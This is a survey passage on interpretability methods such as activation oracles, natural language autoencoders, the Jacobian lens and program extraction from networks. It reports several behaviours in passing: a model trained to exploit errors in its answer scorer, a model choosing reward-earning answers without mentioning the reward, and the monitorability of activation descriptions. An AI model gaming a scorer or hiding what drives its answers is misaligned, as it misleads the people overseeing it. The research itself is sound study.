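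| Main cause of agreement | Expected result without labels | Expected effect of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | High agreement for both collections | Scrambled labels reduce it only slightly |
| People's choice of pictures | High agreement only for people's photographs | The difference between collections remains |
| Human labels | Low agreement for both collections | Ordinary labels raise it and scrambled ones do not |

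If several causes contribute, the sizes of the differences would show how much each one matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues' results give a hint about the effect of labels. DINOv2, which learned without labels, scored highest on broad categories before realignment, at 57%. But it learned from pictures that people had taken, so the version trained without labels on pictures from automatic cameras would be the most informative.

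## Describing internal states in words

AlphaZero's new chess concepts had no names, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples. Most attempts to make language models readable instead use existing words, with one model describing another's internal state for a person to read. Such a description can be true of the text the second model was processing, the information in its activation, or how it uses that information. Claims about the text are the easiest to check and the least useful, because anybody can read the text. A faithful description has to be true, not just plausible, about what the model represents or computes.

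### Labels for single features

Automated descriptions began with single units. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave a language model texts on which a neuron was strongly active and had it write a label for the neuron. A model given only the label then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The same procedure works for SAE features.

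Suppose a feature's activation is 8 on "sparrow", 8 on "heron", 0 on "robin" and 0 on "table", because another feature has absorbed "robin". A model given the label "birds" predicts activations of 10, 10, 10 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.58, but it would be 1 if the test left out "robin". A high score therefore means little unless the test texts include the cases where the label might fail.

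Later scoring methods are often simpler. A model reads the label and tries to identify which texts in a mixed set activate the feature. This makes it easier to check many labels. But both methods test only whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not whether it describes what the network does with the feature. Each label also covers just one of the many features that are active at once.

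### Asking a second model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier researchers had trained a separate model for each narrow task. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted one oracle that could answer any question.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the activations get into the oracle. The model under study, called the target, processes a text, and the researcher records its activations at the last ten tokens. The oracle's prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question. At an early layer, the oracle's own activation r at each placeholder becomes

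r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖,

where h is the matching activation from the target. This is the same operation as steering, but here its purpose is to describe h. The oracle learns from about a million examples, which include questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words around the recorded tokens.

One test uses target models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle receives only the activations, and it cannot find the word by recovering the text because the word never appears there. In many other tests, it could find the answer that way. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. They also list false and vague answers as problems with current oracles, and propose using better conversational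 training data and activations from several layers. According to Torrielli and colleagues, Jakkli and co-authors found that about half of one oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

Oracles also need training questions with known answers, and researchers seldom know what an activation contains.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, works like a sparse autoencoder with an English text in the middle instead of a list of features:

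1. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads only the description and computes an estimate R(z).
3. Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text up to some point and summarises what a language model might be attending to there. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

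In the next stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from these descriptions by ordinary gradient descent. A penalty also helps keep the descriptions readable.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

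1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Supervised training brings it to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. With the supervised start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The writing still got steadily worse during training.

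### Editing a description

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see how the edit affects the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, using a couplet for which an earlier Claude model had planned the rhyme "rabbit" in advance. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned rabbits repeatedly. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break.

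The edit worked about half the time. At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

Another edit avoids this problem because it does not name the answer. Opus 4.6 had instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. This is better evidence that the reconstructed difference affects an earlier step. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public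 version of the model.

Both edits test the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser. The difference between a "mouse" text and a "rabbit" text might steer the model towards mice even if the original description was wrong about rabbits. A useful control would make the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector worked equally well, the original edit's success would not be evidence that the original description was true.

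### False details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims about the thing described. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had another model extract and check the claims about each text. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description gave the correct topic but also falsely stated that the text referred to a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok".

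Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also true more often. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. That rate also covers only claims about the input. Nobody can look up whether a model "suspects" something, so applying these rules of thumb to claims about its reasoning assumes that the verbaliser makes the same kinds of error there.

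### Concepts that are ready to be put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method that needs no second model. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, they average the slopes

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

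over token positions and 1,000 texts, where h is the activation at that layer and h_final is the final activation at the same or a later token. The lens then treats Jh as if it were the final activation, so that each word's score depends on the product of Jh with that word's output vector. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever role the activation plays in one sentence.

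When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in fact 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "ant" vector probably wasn't just encoding the answer "6".

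Every word in the vocabulary has its own lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part never accounts for more than about 10% of its variance, but has a disproportionate effect. Without using the lens, they found a direction for each intermediate fact, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variance, changed it in only 28%, and in 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

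A description of the J-space can correctly name a concept that the model represents but that has no effect on the output in question. In one experiment, a model read a Spanish passage and then either named a famous author in the passage's language or continued the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

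In the other experiment, the model continued a text whose lines all had about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked how long the lines were. If a description omits a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

If these results hold more widely, words may be well suited to describing the steps in a model's deliberate reasoning but poorly suited to describing the routine processing behind fluent text. Words can describe more than the 10% measured with the lens, which covers only concepts that fit into one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops a way to read out longer names. A reader may understand less of an activation than the higher percentages for NLAs suggest, because the reconstructor can use a phrase such as "an unfinished name in a Korean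 chronicle" to infer many properties of the activation that the description doesn't state.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

A verbaliser is a language model that has learned facts of its own. If an activation shows that a text is about France, the verbaliser can supply "Paris" whether or not the target model has learned the capital. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this affects two earlier methods, one of which, like oracles, trains the verbaliser on questions and answers.

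As a baseline, an ordinary copy of the model received the original text and the question, but no activations. On six kinds of factual question, this baseline and the trained verbaliser both averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B. Such questions cannot show that a verbaliser reads the target model's knowledge, because the input text is enough to answer them.

Li and colleagues then trained target models on three versions of biographies of imaginary people. In the first, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the same facts among the people. In the third, they invented both the names and the attributes. The trained verbaliser, which had not learned the biographies, scored as follows.

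| Question | Facts that fit the names | Shuffled facts | Invented names and attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Favourite board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Favourite music | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Favourite sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Favourite food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Favourite drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled facts are the most informative test. The verbaliser had already learned all the possible answers, which was not true of the invented facts, but it could no longer infer the right one from the name, and its accuracy fell sharply. When it was given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones that model had learned.

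In the reverse test, only the verbaliser had learned the invented biographies. A faithful verbaliser should have been unable to answer, but this one scored between 0.12 and 0.45. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain the lowest scores but is unlikely to explain the highest.

The secret-word test, however, shows that verbalisers can convey information that is not in the text, although success on ordinary factual questions does not show that they are doing so. An oracle's prompt is the same for all 20 secret words, so without the activations it could be right at most one time in twenty. The four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested did much better. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that NLAs can also recover most of the secret words from the difference between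 the activations of the trained model and the original.

The same doubt affects one of the best results for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had one model audit another, which researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. With an NLA, the auditor could identify this cause of the target's misalignment without access to its training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights may have supplied part of the explanation. The correct discovery may be enough for an auditor, but this possibility weakens the result as evidence that the NLA translates activations faithfully.

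### Confidence

A description that is sometimes wrong could still be useful if it came with a reliable measure of confidence. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, using 6,000 questions per oracle. In one method, the oracle wrote a number from 0 to 100. In another, it answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. A third method, forced choice, scored each of the 20 candidate words directly. Separation, reported below, is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

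| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Separation, written number | Separation, agreement | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The models' written confidence scores did not help identify correct answers. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative.

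The free answers also understated what the oracles could detect. Most wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", but on those questions the oracles picked the right word in a third to a half of cases under forced choice. A vague description may therefore result from how the oracle puts information into words rather than from a lack of information. However, forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which nobody has when looking for unfamiliar concepts.

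### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it. "The tall man in the red hat" may lead someone to the right person at a party even if that person is a woman. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection to NLAs. It argues that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that the text describes what the activation does.

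*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, draft, October 2026) tests the objection on one published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each trial compares the NLA's description of an activation with another description. The reconstructor turns both into vectors, and the description whose vector is closer in direction to the real activation wins.

The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the right description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance.

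The reconstructor was more sensitive to a harmless change of wording than to a false claim. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between the vectors, by 1.78 degrees, while making one claim false increased it by only 0.06 degrees. Using a description from another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human reader, because it trained with the verbaliser and its output is compared with the real activation, which people never see. But the test assumes that the original description is true. Since NLAs confabulate, some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, giving a reader no reason to prefer the original. This would pull the result towards 50%, so the NLA may convey somewhat more truth than 60.2% suggests. The edited claims concerned only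 the content of the conversations, so the experiment does not show how well NLAs describe a model's plans or reasoning.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, also supports the objection. They started one NLA on plausible descriptions and another on implausible ones. After training, the two explained nearly the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68. A model acting as judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. The judge rated plausibility, not truth, but the result suggests that training an NLA on reconstruction does little to remove false claims from its descriptions.

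Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify another weakness in the loss, which can give the same reward to descriptions with different meanings. Suppose that one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally well. The best single guess for either description is (0, 0), with a squared error of 1, so both get the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead train the verbaliser with a model of all the activations that fit a description. They report that this preserves the gains in usefulness from ordinary training while limiting the growth of confabulation.

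As a more direct remedy, Denamganaï proposes rewarding the NLA for ranking true descriptions above false alternatives. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. It also evaluates each claim separately, so a false claim is harder to hide among true ones. But this evaluation checks only whether a claim is true of the activation, not whether the model uses the information.

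### Whether the descriptions show levels

A description would have to show how general each concept is and how it relates to the others to make a hierarchy readable. NLA descriptions mix claims of different generality. The Korean example included one claim about a dynasty's records and another about a king named Jungjong. But a separate model sorted these claims by specificity afterwards. The descriptions don't have to show that one concept contains another, or that the model being described derived one from the other.

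The mixture may also come from the initial supervised training. Opus 4.5 wrote the example summaries under instructions to consider patterns "across multiple levels simultaneously", including the wording, the meaning and the genre. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the style of the summaries persisted through later training. Researchers could test this influence by starting one NLA on summaries of only broad themes and another on summaries of only details. If reinforcement learning restored the missing level in each, that would be better evidence that both levels are useful for describing the activations.

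Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model follows. The Jacobian lens comes closer, because researchers can compare its results at different layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 and finally 49. This shows the order of the steps, but the reader has to recognise how they are connected. When Sonnet 4.5 was thinking about citrus fruits, the lens showed both "fruit" and "orange", but not that an orange is a kind of fruit.

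Interventions can supply some of the missing relations. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed all three answers appropriately. A country concept that affects the answers to several questions is more like a level of abstraction than one that affects only the country's name. Of 192 swaps across several types of concept, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Success varied widely between types of concept, and swaps of number words worked poorly.

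Denamganaï's comparisons could test descriptions of such relations. For example, in one description the model might identify a spider and then recall its number of legs, while a rival description reverses the order. Swaps at different layers would show which is right without relying on the NLA. If a description beats only rivals that name the wrong animal, it would identify the concepts but not the hierarchy.

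### Whether people can use the descriptions

The readers in most of these experiments were other models. Models judged whether NLA descriptions revealed known facts, and a model carried out the audit. Denamganaï used the reconstructor because testing people at the necessary scale was impractical. Two of Fraser-Taliente's co-authors read 186 descriptions, but only to check an automatic grader. These experiments therefore do not measure whether the descriptions help people predict what a model will do.

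The closest case comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. From this, the researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. The descriptions led to a specific prediction that could have been wrong, but this is a single success that the researchers chose to report.

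In a proper test, people would predict a model's answers after a change to the prompt. One group would see only the prompt, a second would also see an NLA description, and a third would see a summary of the prompt as long as the description. The third group matters because Denamganaï cites work by Anurin suggesting that published NLAs largely summarise their input. A fourth group would get descriptions with one important claim changed. If people predicted no better with an NLA description than with a summary, they would have learned nothing useful from the description about the model's internal state. If changing the claim did not make their predictions worse, they were probably not relying on it.

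## Writing learned abstractions as code or explicit concepts

A false claim in a prose description can go unnoticed because no output depends on it. If the description is written as code, anyone can run it on a new input and compare the result with the network's behavior. They can also change one line, predict the effect and check the prediction. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) point out in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* that a program can also replace part of a network, so an error in the program becomes an error in the network's output.

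Running a program tests only its outputs, and a lookup table can produce every correct output without having any levels of abstraction. A program that matches a network's outputs captures the network's abstractions only if its intermediate variables also match something inside the network.

### Extracting a program after training

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built an automatic method called MIPS for recurrent networks. If xᵢ is the i-th item in the input list, the network's hidden state h follows

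hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), with output yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

MIPS has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights. Many changes of coordinates for the hidden state leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so MIPS picks one in which the parts of the state interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
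3. Translate the hidden states into bits or whole numbers. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Find simple formulas for f and g in terms of those bits or numbers, and put them into a Python loop.

For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, enough to represent two bits. The resulting program does ordinary column addition in base two, where c and d are the next two digits and b is the carry. The output digit is the exclusive or of all three, and the new carry is 1 if b + c + d is greater than 1. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not establish.

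MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had kept only the tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half the tasks even with a perfect network. Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries into the table of states. On other tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used a continuous quantity that could not be translated into whole numbers.

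One task was to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, MIPS wrote a program in which variables start at values such as 198 and 483 and one line computes b − c − d − e + x + 480. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are correct Python, so writing an abstraction in Python does not by itself make it readable.

### Programs from transformers

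*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extended program extraction to small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The method first translates the whole network into RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. This translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones, but it is far too long to read. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines.

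They then remove every part that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with named operations such as "previous position". This leaves three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent one.

Another program copies a string in which no token occurs twice. It records which token came before each position, finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one, and outputs the token at that position. The reader can see that the second step uses the result of the first. Natural language autoencoders do not reliably describe this kind of relation.

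Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. Where the models had learned to handle strings longer than those in training, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 artificial languages. They failed on all six tasks where the models had not learned to do this. This suggests that a model is easier to read if it has learned a general rule, but the failures on the other five languages show that generalisation does not guarantee success. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

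Hayes and colleagues tried a less complete translation on larger models. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of where an attention head attends and asked it for a Python function that predicts this from the text. The score compares the real attention weights A with the predicted ones Â:

Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â).

If a head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Hayes and colleagues report averages of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, although their appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. These figures use the best program in the whole collection for each head. For over 95% of heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, that program was written for a different head.

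Replacing a quarter of the attention heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. In TinyLlama, however, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and seem to contribute little, so a program that imitates them explains little. The programs predict only where a head attends, while the network's own weights still determine what information it moves.

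Extracting code from a network is easier when the network was written as a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the weights of game-playing networks directly. Other models could translate one of these networks, which played Breakout, into Python that matched it in every game state. But the two written networks that played well used only 4% and 6% of their weights, whereas a conventionally trained network used nearly all of its weights.

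### Networks trained to be readable

Designers can instead train a system to be readable. For example, *Weights to Code* (2026) describes a transformer whose computation gradually becomes discrete during training, so that people can read a program from it at the end.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This is a strict version of the connection cost that made evolved networks modular.

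The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each involve a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which shows that the models relied on it.

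One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. With two open brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a flat list of the same length. In a nested list of 40 tokens, it falls to 0.05, below the average for the short flat list. The model did mistake long nested lists for flat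 ones, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models' failure is good evidence that the circuit describes a real method rather than an accident of sparse training.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers broader evidence of readability, reporting that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

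Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit for colons had a weaker effect.

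### Concepts that people can correct

A concept model predicts named concepts and uses them to produce its answer. People usually have to label every concept in the training data. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, need labels only for the broadest ones:

1. Train a model on the broad labels, so that it learns a vector for each broad concept.
2. Train a two-level sparse autoencoder, modelled on H-SAE, on these vectors. It might find "apple" and, one level down, "red apple".
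3. Use the discovered features to label the training images automatically.
4. Train a new model on the broad labels and the discovered ones together. People can work out what a discovered concept means from the images that activate it most.

For each broad concept, the final model computes a vector for "present", c⁺, and one for "absent", c⁻, and combines them according to its estimate p that the concept is present:

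c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

If the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.3 but a person can see an apple, the person sets the probability to 1 and the model recomputes its answer. Confirming "red apple" can also update "apple", because the first implies the second.

The table below compares the accuracy of the answers with that of an ordinary network and a plain concept model whose answer depends only on the predicted values of the broad concepts. The last column shows the chance that an image with a discovered concept scores higher for that concept than an image without it.

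| Images | Ordinary network | Plain concept model | Multi-level model | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to add | 94% | 23% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Shapes | 89% | 78% | 87% | 0.93 |
| Birds | 80% | 65% | 73% | 0.84 |
| Animals | 98% | 97% | 97% | 0.85 |
| Kitchens | 63% | 60% | 58% | 0.79 |

The multi-level model is one to seven percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The last column includes only discovered concepts that matched one on a prepared list with a score above 0.7, so it does not show how many of the other discovered concepts would make sense to a person. Only the kitchen images had labels for testing both discovered levels.

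The digit results also suggest that concept vectors carry a lot of information that the labels do not name. The plain model recognised the broad concepts almost perfectly but added the digits correctly only 23% of the time, while an earlier design with the same labels and a vector for each concept reached 92%. This may be why corrections have unpredictable effects. Correcting discovered concepts often improved the answers, but for some concepts it made no difference or made the answers worse.

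### Learners that write their own abstractions

A learner that writes its abstractions as programs needs no extraction. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, built such a system for simple games and called it TheoryCoder-2. A language model, GPT-4o, writes three kinds of code:

- Abstract actions, each with conditions and effects. "Unlock" might require the agent to have a key and result in an open door.
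- Python functions that check whether a condition such as "has key" holds in the current state of the game.
- A Python model of how each small move, such as "left", changes the state.

One planner finds a sequence of abstract actions that reaches the goal. A second planner uses the detailed model to turn each action into moves. When the detailed model makes a wrong prediction, GPT-4o receives the errors and revises the code.

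Ahmed and colleagues tested the system on mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and two sets of small adventure games, in an order that let it reuse what it had learned. The table gives the number of tokens the language models used. WorldCoder, an earlier system, also writes a Python model but has no abstract actions. The reasoning model, o4-mini, plans without writing code.

| Task | TheoryCoder-2 | Without reuse | Reasoning model | WorldCoder |
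|---|---|---|---|---|
| First maze | 21,378 | 21,378 | 5,173 | 56,360 |
| Unlocking a door | 33,116 | 33,116 | 5,705 | 97,938 |
| Several rooms, first layout | 1,961 | 44,725 | 40,960 | 119,330 |
| All 13 tasks | 121,529 | 268,241 | 157,206 | 437,719 |

At first, TheoryCoder-2 used more tokens to learn its abstractions than it saved by reusing them, but it then needed few tokens for the harder levels. In three later games, it used none because it already had the code it needed. It solved two of the three layouts with several rooms. No competing system solved both of those, and every system failed the third. The version without reuse solved about as many tasks, so reuse mainly reduced the number of tokens used.

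The games were also a favourable setting, because the system received each state as a text list of objects and the researchers gave it small examples of abstract actions to show how general such actions should be. Its checks depended on how the game described objects. When the game labelled doors "open_door" and "closed_door", the code wrongly treated opened doors as having disappeared. Listing "closed" and "locked" as properties of a door fixed the problem. A person can find such an error by reading the code, but the code does not show how GPT-4o arrived at the abstraction.

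### A readable model of the world

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis proposes to do something similar for the whole world. The goal is a model that people could study to learn, for instance, how to make AI systems safe, without having to trust an AI agent. A compression process would search for the shortest description of a large and varied dataset, measuring length in a language that people already understand, such as Python.

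If Python turns out to be a poor language for describing the world, the compressor would first define a better one and write the rest in it. Ruthenis argues that a reader could still learn this language, because the shortest way to define it would be a chain of definitions, each simple for someone who knows the earlier ones. A reader could choose any term, trace its definition back to plain Python, and then work forward again. Ruthenis compares the task to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

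Ruthenis requires only the result to be symbolic, not the process that learns it, and accepts that earlier attempts to learn by searching through symbolic structures failed. Much of the process is still missing. Ruthenis considers learning an abstraction from many samples highly tractable, although the factoring procedure still has trouble with synergy. Recognising a known abstraction in shifting data has a conceptual account but no formal one. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into suitable samples, and calls that task "basically greenfield".

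A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from data, thought the plan would require a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it. Researchers there already use neural methods and hierarchical representations, and the commenter could not see what advantage Ruthenis had over them. Ruthenis answered that the plan draws on different theory, but offered to give details only in private. Another commenter warned that an accurate model of the world would contain models of agents, and that these models might try to manipulate its users. Ruthenis regards this as a serious risk and suggests leaving agents out of the data where possible, for example by modelling only biology.

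### Whether the shortest description would be readable

The two programs for adding five numbers support Ruthenis, since the shorter one is much easier to read. But short code can also be obscure. This Python expression gives the number of days in month m, ignoring leap years:

28+(m+m//8)%2+2%m+1//m*2

The formula has 24 characters. Looking the answer up in a list of the twelve month lengths takes 42, but anyone can check the list, whereas the formula's terms don't correspond to anything in the calendar. Ruthenis expects some of this "code-golfing" and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. Such adjustments would weaken the proposal's main attraction, because penalizing obscure tricks requires defining what people find readable, which Ruthenis hopes to avoid.

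Measuring length in Python also gives only a weak preference for Python-like descriptions. If K_L(x) is the length of the shortest description of x in a language L, then

K_Python(x) ≤ K_L(x) + c,

where c is the length of a Python program that interprets L and does not depend on x. Suppose that a readable description of some data takes 10 billion bits, while one in an alien language takes 9.9 billion plus a million for the interpreter. The compressor will choose the alien language. Everything then depends on whether the cheapest interpreter is also a good textbook.

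Ruthenis argues that the compressor would not define its language through a neural network, because each parameter would make the description longer. But a description can generate parameters instead of listing them. A short Python program can create a network from a fixed random seed, train it on the data decoded so far and use its predictions to decode the rest. The program's length hardly depends on the number of weights. A readable hierarchy could still give a shorter total description if it predicted the data better, but nobody has shown that it would.

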